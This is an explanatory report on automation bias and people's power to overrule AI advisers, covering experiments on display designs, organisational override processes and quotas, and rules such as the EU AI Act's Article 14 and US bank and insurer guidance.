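Zillow Offers is a well-known example of a business that lost money on automated pricing. Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell, and used algorithms to help forecast their prices. In November 2021 it told shareholders that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

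These losses alone don't show that anyone deferred to an algorithm because Zillow had invested so much in it. The company could have lost the same amount if its staff had trusted bad forecasts, if they had doubted the forecasts but lacked the power to lower an offer, or if managers had knowingly bid high to buy more homes. To tell these apart, we would need records of which prices staff tried to correct and how managers responded. Even with those records, we couldn't compare Zillow with an otherwise identical company that had less money at stake. Whatever part the investment played in the overpayments, it didn't stop Zillow from abandoning the business about three years after starting it.

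## Which ways of presenting advice help people reject errors?

Being able to overrule an AI adviser helps people little if they can't tell when it is wrong. Designers can make errors easier to notice by changing when the advice appears, what comes with it, or what people must do before accepting it. Researchers have tested several such designs, but they didn't vary what the system cost or who made it, so any claim that a design would counter the effect of investment is an inference.

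### Judging before seeing the advice

A recommendation that people see first can act as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. One remedy is to make them record their own decision before they see the advice.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three fictional defendants from witness testimonies. A supposed AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its first two ratings matched the testimonies, but its third contradicted them. Participants could confirm or modify each rating. Half did this before giving their own verdict, while the others gave their verdict of high, medium or low before seeing the rating.

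In the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the wrong rating gave the right initial verdict, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. But most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating too. Their share of right answers fell to 43 per cent, against 34 per cent for the other group when the rating was on their screen, a difference that was not statistically significant.

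Few people fully adopted the wrong rating. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the right verdict, 10 agreed with the AI, and the other 32 must have chosen "medium". A doctor or loan officer facing a yes-or-no decision has no middle option, so we can't tell from this experiment how many people would follow the AI's wrong advice in such a decision.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer testimonies and gave wrong ratings in three cases. After seeing the ratings, 31.3 per cent of those who had first judged without them were right in all three, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others. But Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen on pre-trial risk, in which people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

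Practising without the AI may not protect people either. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 197 people to diagnose a fictional disease by checking whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. The AI was always wrong about samples with one mix of cells. People who began without the AI misclassified 7 per cent of these samples, but 37 per cent once they had its advice. Those who began with the AI also got 37 per cent wrong, and they still got 33 per cent wrong after the researchers switched it off.

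This second group is a problem for judgement-first procedures, because staff who have worked with a system for months may already repeat its mistakes in their own first judgements.

Judging first also takes time, because staff have to work out an answer even when the AI's would have been fine. But it gives the organisation a record of what people thought before they saw the advice. The organisation can then count how often the advice led staff to change a right answer to a wrong one, which an override rate doesn't measure.

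### Making people stop and think

Having people judge first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can continue. Other kinds make people wait for the advice or request it. The best-known test of all three is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people looked at a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The forcing functions made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions, though Agudo and colleagues note that no group avoided automation bias completely.

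*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that forcing also made participants less likely to accept correct suggestions, and that they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

A design that reduces over-reliance can therefore increase the total number of errors. Suppose every decision is yes or no, and the design makes people 15 percentage points less likely to accept wrong advice and 5 points less likely to accept right advice. If the system is wrong in 400 of 1,000 cases, the design prevents 60 errors and causes 30. If the system is wrong in only 50 of the 1,000, the design prevents about 8 errors and causes about 48.

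In general, if the two reductions are a and b and the system's error rate is e, the design reduces errors only when

e > b ÷ (a + b)

In the example, the system has to be wrong more than a quarter of the time. This restates the earlier break-even point for useful overruling. The required error rate is lower if wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections. Most experiments use very inaccurate advice, so a design that succeeds in one of them could still do harm with an accurate system.

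Later tests had less encouraging results than the 2021 experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who might seem to need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) refers to work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

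Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing with a language model in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They showed 214 people GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with deliberate errors in three of the tasks. Before reviewing each draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

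People who examined assumptions were the least likely to accept a flawed draft, and those who considered changes were the most likely. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Participants rated the questions about changes as more helpful, so their ratings were a poor guide to which design worked.

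The published results are also inconsistent. The assumptions group had the highest unadjusted accuracy, but it ranks last in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The model also reverses which tasks were harder, so errors may have been coded as correct answers. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that any of the questions helped.

### Explanations that make checking easier

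In many experiments, people don't reject wrong advice more often when the AI explains its reasoning, even though the explanation could help them spot the flaw. Some explanations make them more likely to accept errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking an explanation often takes about as much effort as doing the task oneself, so people skip it.

Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's route, and the line went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

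Among 340 people, highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which are tiring to solve. People followed the AI's mistakes more often when it gave written directions ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route, and about as often as when it gave no explanation. In a further test, the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

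A simple model shows why the effort of checking matters. If a wrong answer causes a loss of C and the advice is wrong with probability p, a check that always finds the error is worth making when it takes less effort than p × C. If C is 10 and p is 20 per cent, people will put up to 2 units of effort into a check.

| Way of checking the advice | Effort | Worth it if p is 20%? | Worth it if p is 5%? |
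|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a small maze | 1 | Yes | No |
| Solving a large maze | 6 | No | No |
| Following written directions in a large maze | 5 | No | No |
| Following a highlighted route in a large maze | 1 | Yes | No |
| Noticing that the route turns blue | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

The last column could describe people who think an expensive system is rarely wrong. They would stop checking the highlighted route but would still notice the blue line, because seeing it takes almost no effort. If investment makes people trust a system more, explanations will have to make errors very obvious to have the same effect.

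In the model, people also check more when mistakes cost them more. Consistent with this, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Greiner and colleagues found that incentives increased reliance on an algorithm, but their algorithm was much better than the participants, so people in both studies may have been trying harder to be right.

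Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, found more mixed results. They asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then showed them an AI's opinion, which was wrong about half the time. Compared with people on fixed pay, those who could lose a large bonus followed right advice more often and resisted wrong advice about as well, while those who could lose only a small bonus were worse at resisting wrong advice. The effects were tiny, and overall accuracy stayed at 48 to 49 per cent. Explanations also increased over-reliance.

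The mazes suited explanations unusually well because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may be fluent and consistent, and finding the flaw may take as much medical knowledge as making the diagnosis.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

An AI adviser could present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, an approach called evaluative AI. People then have to decide for themselves because there is no recommendation to accept, but the system can still mislead them by selecting the wrong evidence.

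The closest recent experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and asked them to assess each verdict. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. For each claim, participants could open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict, and they chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

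People followed 73.4 per cent of the right verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation made a detectable difference. Nearly everyone looked at some of the evidence, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links. Putting the evidence on the same screen may have led more people to look at it, but the participants had also signed up for a study about checking facts.

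Since everyone could open the documents, the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would have accepted without them. In a few preliminary sessions, the researchers asked people to judge the claims themselves, with no time limit. The first participants often concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people pay attention to the AI. The participants' focus on the documents was a problem for this experiment, but it hints that showing people evidence could reduce over-reliance.

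Reading evidence takes time and can lead to a lot of unnecessary research. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was wrong about 50 claims in 1,000, they would do more research on about 284 claims, and the AI would be wrong about only about 32 of those. The extra work would be worthwhile if publishing a wrong verdict were more than about eight times as harmful as researching a claim unnecessarily. A newspaper might accept this extra work, though a busy clinic might not.

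People who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less (r = −0.29). This is only a correlation, but if a system's price raises trust, the people most impressed by it might be the least likely to open the documents. Leaving out the AI's verdict could then matter more for expensive systems. The AI tested was Qwen2.5-14B, which is small and weak by late-2026 standards, so its mistakes may have been unusually easy to spot.

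### Telling people how accurate the system is

If people overestimate a system, the simplest remedy is to tell them how often it is right. They can compare a measured accuracy rate with their own accuracy, which they can't do with the trustworthiness labels described earlier.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with 545 Americans. Participants read five transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. After guessing who was telling the truth in each transcript, they saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, depending on the group, and half the participants learned how many it got right.

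| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in people's own accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When people didn't know the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whether it was good or bad. They expected it to be right about 60 per cent of the time, so disclosing its accuracy made a difference only when it was below that.

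When people didn't know how bad the poor adviser was, it significantly reduced their accuracy, from about 31 per cent to 26. When its accuracy was disclosed, people started at about 25 per cent and stayed there, so disclosure seems to have prevented the loss. But the two groups ended up almost equally accurate, and the first lost more because it had started higher. That initial difference was probably luck, since nobody had yet seen the AI's guesses. The fall in switching is therefore stronger evidence for disclosure than the accuracy results.

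The participants also learned how well the AI had done on the transcripts in front of them, whereas a hospital would know only how well its system had done on earlier patients.

Telling people how accurate a system is is easy once someone has measured it, but it can't show them which recommendations are wrong. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases and learns that the AI is right in 95 per cent. If their errors are independent and both answers are equally common, the AI is right in about 83 per cent of their disagreements. The doctor should therefore follow the AI unless there is a specific reason to think a case is different. Telling doctors about a good system's accuracy could thus lead them to accept more of its wrong recommendations but make fewer errors overall.

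In practice, users often don't get this information. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. The system doesn't display the second figure, so officials probably don't know it. The two figures don't prove over-reliance, since the first covers all ratings and the second only the high ones. But an official who knew that most prisoners rated high-risk don't reoffend might check a high rating more carefully.

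A general warning might also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments with simulated tissue samples in which warnings reduced how much people adopted a biased AI's mistakes.

### Planting errors on purpose

To test airport security screeners, software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener finds out straight afterwards that it was a test. An employer could test staff in a similar way by occasionally replacing an AI adviser's right answer with a wrong one.

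The experiments described here planted errors only to measure over-reliance, so they can't show whether planting errors regularly would keep people alert. One reason to expect some benefit is that people would find errors more often when they checked. In the earlier example of a system that is wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases, planting an error in one of every 100 cases would cut the checking time per error found from 83 minutes to less than 8.

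The employer would also know the right answer in the planted cases, which it often doesn't in real ones, so it could measure over-reliance directly. It would need many tests to judge one person, though. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured success rate of 60 per cent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

In this example, planted errors would outnumber real ones ten to one. Staff who became suspicious enough to catch them might start rejecting correct advice too. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, because practice at spotting absurd diagnoses may not help staff catch subtle mistakes. And the employer would have to correct each planted error before it did harm. That is possible with a loan application that can wait an hour, but a false sepsis alert could lead to treatment within minutes.

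Feedback would probably be essential, because without it Jones and colleagues' students kept following a chatbot that was always wrong.

### When the deference comes from investment

Investment could make people defer for more than one reason, and each needs a different remedy. The last two columns of the table are inferences, because no experiment here tested the designs against either cause.

| Design | Main result | Main cost | Would it help if a high price raised trust? | Would it help if staff faced penalties for overruling? |
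|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | No significant gain in final accuracy (Agudo and colleagues) | A full decision in every case | A little, if people stick to their first answer | Perhaps, if the record protects them |
| Forced deliberation | No significant gain over no questions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Delay, annoyance and less use of right advice | Only if thinking reveals the error | No |
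| Explanations | Fewer errors accepted in large mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | May make wrong advice more convincing | Yes, if the error is obvious at a glance | A little, by giving staff reasons to cite |
| Evidence displays | 36% of wrong verdicts used, with no comparison group (Warren and colleagues) | Reading time and needless research | Yes, if the verdict is left out | A little, by giving staff evidence to cite |
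| Accuracy disclosure | Less switching to poor advisers (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | Doesn't identify the wrong cases | Yes, probably the most direct remedy | Only if it also changes whom others blame |
| Planted errors | Not tested as a remedy in these experiments | Extra errors and possible distrust of right advice | Yes, if people get feedback | Yes, if managers reward staff for catching them |

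Telling people how accurate a system is should work well against the influence of its price, because they no longer need to guess its accuracy from what it cost. It would probably do less to reduce the sunk-cost effect.

Penalties for overruling advice are harder to counter by changing how the advice is displayed. Suppose a design helps a loan officer notice a problem, raising her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong from 40 to 70 per cent. In the earlier model of disagreement, if she faced only paperwork and blame for mistaken overrulings, her threshold for overruling the system would be 64 per cent, so she would now overrule it. If every overruling also cost her part of a bonus, the threshold would be 80 per cent, and she would still follow advice she thought was probably wrong.

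Recording a person's judgement before she sees the system's advice could make her more willing to overrule it. If the record shows that she was right at first, she may be blamed for following wrong advice as well as for overruling the system, so following it becomes less safe for her. But the record could also embarrass managers who had promised that the system would outperform their staff.

Managers also decide which designs to install. An organisation that bought an AI adviser to save time has a reason to remove delays, first judgements and long evidence displays. Officials using RisCanvi need a colleague's approval to change a rating, so a clearer screen might help them find more errors without making them more willing to correct those errors.

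## Which rules inside organisations and in law protect the power to overrule?

Managers can make it harder for staff to overrule an AI system by penalising them for it or requiring a colleague's approval, and a clearer screen doesn't remove those obstacles. Protecting the power to overrule therefore means limiting what managers can demand of staff and making it easier for an organisation to admit that a purchase has failed. Lawmakers and regulators have begun to require some of this, but few of the requirements apply yet.

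### Making it easier to abandon a purchase

An executive who is ready to drop a disappointing system has less reason to discourage staff from overruling it. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to get people to respond to evidence that a project is failing. The three that worked best were making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, and judging people by how they made the decision rather than how it turned out.

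Later research supports these remedies only in part. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) failed to reproduce the benefit of judging people by how they decide, first with materials that copied the originals as closely as they could and then with a stronger form of accountability.

How well advance targets work may also depend on who sets them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments in which senior executives tended to stick with failing product launches. Having them commit at launch to decision rules they had written themselves did little to change this. Perhaps people find it easy to reinterpret their own rules, in which case someone other than the buyer should write and apply the rule for an AI adviser. Giving the executives better information also did little, so a hospital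 can't assume that a clear record of a system's mistakes will persuade the person who bought the system.

Another remedy is to have someone new review the project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in 1989 in a working organisation, because most earlier evidence came from students. They found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and for later ones, but no support for lowering the risk of project failure as a way to reduce escalation. A new reviewer should help most if people escalate to justify their own choices, which is the part of Staw's theory that Białek and colleagues could not reproduce. But a new reviewer also has less reputation to lose, which could help even if Staw was wrong about this.

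A stopping rule has to specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose a hospital will switch off a sepsis model unless at least 20 per cent of its alerts are correct. If the true figure is 12 per cent, as it was for the Epic Sepsis Model, and the hospital checks only 30 alerts, the model will pass by luck about one time in seven. A better model, with 25 per cent correct, will fail about one time in five. With 300 alerts, the poor model will almost never pass and the better one will fail about one time in 50. If the rule doesn't fix the number of alerts in advance, a manager who is committed to the system can keep asking for a few more months of data.

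This research measured whether decision-makers persisted with a project, and none of it concerned AI advisers. We can only guess whether nurses or loan officers would overrule a system more readily after their employer adopted a stopping rule.

### What staff should have to answer for

Accountability can make staff more or less likely to follow an AI adviser, depending on what they have to justify. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission errors (missing events the aid failed to flag) and commission errors (following its wrong advice). Those who had to justify their response times or their performance on the manual tracking task did not improve in this way. A hospital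 that judges nurses by how fast they clear alerts is using a kind of accountability that didn't help in this experiment.

A later study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a similar benefit. In it, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

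Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. Imposed accountability made no difference to the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because professionals already assume that they will have to explain a mistake. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors, but that is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

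Accountability for results can also have side effects. At the Chinese lender, distrust of the AI did more damage once managers evaluated loan officers on defaults.

### An override process, step by step

A workable process has to cover what happens before, during and after a person overrules the system. The table lists five steps and the state of the evidence for each.

| Step | What the organisation does | Evidence |
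|---|---|---|
| Authority | Names who may overrule which recommendations, without further approval | Partly tested: easier adjustment, with encouragement, reduced late payments (Costello and colleagues) |
| Protection from blame | Judges a mistaken overruling no more harshly than a mistaken acceptance | Only proposed |
| Recorded reason | Asks for a short explanation at the time | Only proposed |
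| Comparison of outcomes | Checks later whether the person or the system was right | Partly tested: feedback helped students resist a bad adviser (Jones and colleagues) |
| Independent review | Gives the results to people with no stake in the purchase | Partly tested in escalation research, not with AI advisers |

The authority to overrule has to be clear to the person who holds it. If the protocol at UC Davis had stated that a nurse may decline a recommended blood test, Beebe might not have felt obliged to do one.

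Protection from blame means that if a patient comes to harm, managers ask the same questions whether the doctor followed the system or rejected it. Doctors can still be held responsible for bad decisions. In the earlier model of disagreement, this moves the threshold for overruling back towards the level that would best serve the patient. Some of the imbalance would remain in medicine because an employer can't bind a jury.

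Recorded reasons help reviewers learn why people disagree with the advice, but only those who overrule it have to do the extra work of writing them. An organisation could keep the record to a few seconds' work, or also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff accepted the advice. Reviewers should compare the reason with the chart or loan file as it stood at the time, because pilots in a study by Mosier and colleagues sincerely remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

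Comparing outcomes requires checking accepted recommendations as well as overruled ones. The earlier reviewer saw 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 were wrong, and overruled 60, rightly in half the cases. Reviewing only those 60 decisions would uncover the 30 wrong overrulings but none of the 20 errors the reviewer accepted. Those 20 are among 940 accepted recommendations, so a random check of 100 acceptances would find only about two.

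Individual scores are even less informative. An employer would need about 190 overrulings with known outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing someone who is right in 60 per cent of overrulings from someone who is only guessing. A person who overrules the system once a week would take almost four years to make that many. It makes more sense to pool a whole department's results and use them to improve the system and the training.

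American bank supervisors used to recommend much of this. In guidance they issued in 2011 and have since withdrawn, they advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides turned out (copy in Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation [FDIC], 2024). They also recommended that the people who validate a model have no stake in whether it passes, have explicit authority to challenge its developers and users, and have their pay tied to the quality of their reviews. One test of the validators' influence was whether the bank had changed models because of their findings. An organisation that buys an AI adviser could hold regular review meetings and still easily fail that test.

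### Override quotas and agreement targets

A manager who worries about rubber-stamping might require staff to overrule a minimum share of recommendations. A manager who wants consistency, or a return on the purchase, might instead set a minimum rate of agreement. Both rules set a quota before anyone has seen the cases.

Suppose staff sort 1,000 recommendations into three groups: 40 that they think have an 80 per cent chance of being wrong, 60 with a 30 per cent chance, and 900 with a 2 per cent chance. Their estimates are accurate, and they overrule the most doubtful recommendations first. The vendor then improves the system, so that the groups contain 20, 30 and 950 recommendations.

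| Rule for staff | Expected errors, original system | Expected errors, improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Never overrule | 68 | 44 |
| Overrule whenever the advice is probably wrong | 44 | 32 |
| Agree with at least 98% of recommendations | 56 | 32 |
| Overrule at least 10% of recommendations | 68 | 92 |

With the original system, the agreement target forces staff to accept 20 recommendations that are probably wrong, and the quota makes them reject 60 that are probably right. The quota cancels the whole benefit of having a reviewer. After the improvement, the agreement target happens to do no harm, because it allows exactly the 20 worthwhile overrulings. The quota now leads to more than twice as many errors as the system would make alone. A manager would have to know how many recommendations were detectably wrong to set either number correctly, and would have to change it whenever the system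 or the cases changed.

These results come from arithmetic, not an experiment on real staff. Staff can also game a target. Someone short of a quota could overrule harmless cases, and someone close to an agreement limit could save overrulings for cases likely to attract complaints.

Targets that limit overrides also hide evidence that a model is failing. According to the FDIC copy of the 2011 guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is often a sign that the model needs revision. If staff may disagree with only 2 per cent of recommendations, the rate will stay at 2 per cent however badly the model deteriorates. The alleged targets for keeping close to nH Predict's estimates would have had the same effect. Under such a target, an executive who had promised the board a high rate of agreement would get one regardless of the model's quality.

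### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in writing the power to overrule into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems used in credit scoring, education, asylum and criminal justice. The people who oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The developer must also help them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

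In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it wrongly places the duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems. It does so because EU product-safety law focuses on whoever supplies the product. But automation bias happens at the organisation using the system, and its causes include the user's motivation and how the employer organises the work. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't set working conditions such as a hospital's discharge targets.

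The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) separately requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support those people. A target for how often staff agree with the system would seem to conflict with the word "authority" if it left them with no practical power to disagree, although courts have yet to decide what the word requires.

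Awareness is also a modest goal. If people respond to a legal warning as Skitka's students did to training about automation errors, the warning will reduce commission errors but not omission errors.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify the identification separately, with exceptions for some policing and border control. Skitka's pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone, but each pair shared a cockpit and a screen. Two people who can't see each other's answers might do better.

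The awareness duty will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias usually requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and in many cases nobody does. Deliberately planting errors in a system's advice would create some cases where the right answer is known, but the Act doesn't require this. Laux and Ruschemeier instead propose that the technical standards due to accompany the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

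Article 14 does not apply yet, partly because those standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and set these dates.

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
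| System already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| System intended for public authorities and already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The third row matters most for the effect of investment. A private bank that starts using an AI adviser in 2027 could keep it for years without Article 14 applying, provided nobody redesigns it significantly. The exempt systems will therefore be the ones that organisations have already built workflows, budgets and careers around. The exemption also gives a company a small reason not to redesign an old system that it ought to replace.

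The July regulation also weakened a duty already in force. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

### American bank supervision

In the United States, the guidance that recommended tracking overrides no longer applies. The three main federal bank supervisors replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new document keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to understand it, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. But it does not discuss overrides, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

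It also has little force. A bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone, although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. And it excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover an adviser built on a language model.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the supervisors would ask for information about how banks use AI.

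In November the office gave its examiners a framework mainly about the excluded systems (OCC, 2026). It uses the government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and includes human controls among its sixteen components. It suggests that banks may rate a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority people hand over to it, and how closely they oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. That should help prevent people from overlooking a system's risks because it is impressive or cheap. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

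A bank can still track overrides voluntarily. The change matters most at a bank where an executive has staked a career on a model, because an employee who wants to know how often staff were right to overrule it can no longer cite a supervisor's recommendation.

### Insurers' coverage decisions

Rules for American health insurers mainly govern who makes the final decision. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the type of plan in the nH Predict lawsuit, require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Since 2023, they have also stated explicitly that insurers must base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Senate Bill 1120, a California law in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and allows only a licensed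 physician or a qualified health professional to do so.

These rules would prevent an insurer from sending out a prediction as if it were a decision, but they do much less to protect the reviewer's independence. An insurer could still give a doctor 120 proposed refusals to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each, and judge the doctor by how many they uphold. It could also discourage doctors from overruling refusals by requiring a reason for every approval but not for every refusal.

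Reviewing only refusals makes sense as a protection for patients, because an unjustified refusal usually harms them more than an unjustified approval. It also counteracts a bias described in the 2011 bank guidance, that people are less likely to challenge a model when its output benefits them. An insurer's managers, for example, have little financial reason to question a prediction that a patient can go home early.

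### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

In 2022 Ben Green, an American researcher on government use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms and argued that the whole approach has two flaws. People often can't do what the policies require, such as recognising which recommendations are wrong. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, by giving the assurance that someone will catch the errors, and shift the blame for failures to front-line staff.

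Much of the evidence on over-reliance supports the first part of his argument. The wording of Article 14 also fits his description, since it assigns human oversight to risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", which leaves overseers with the problems that the engineers could not solve.

But Green's first point is not true everywhere. Hotline staff in Allegheny County and the lenders using Credit2B's slider both seem to have overruled a system to good effect. Both groups had information that the system lacked or had got wrong, and could practically overrule it. These examples suggest that oversight can work under particular conditions, but a general legal requirement does little to create those conditions. Neither example shows that a person can reliably catch the errors of a system that has the same information and is usually better at the task.

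There is less evidence about whether oversight legitimises flawed systems. The American patients and European bank customers in the studies described earlier were more willing to accept AI when a clinician or banker was involved, even though the banker didn't improve the advice. But these studies don't directly test Green's claim, which is about the officials who decide to adopt a system.

Laux and Ruschemeier respond to similar problems by trying to improve oversight. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it, and they call for more empirical research. Green would require a government agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the agency's case.

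Green's proposal is untested, but an agency could produce the evidence it requires with existing methods. It could run the system on past cases with known outcomes, have ordinary staff review the recommendations under their usual workload and targets, and count how often they overrule the system rightly and wrongly. If staff introduced as many errors as they corrected, the agency could no longer cite their oversight as a reason to buy the system. The agency would also learn this before signing a contract, when it would have much less commitment to defend.
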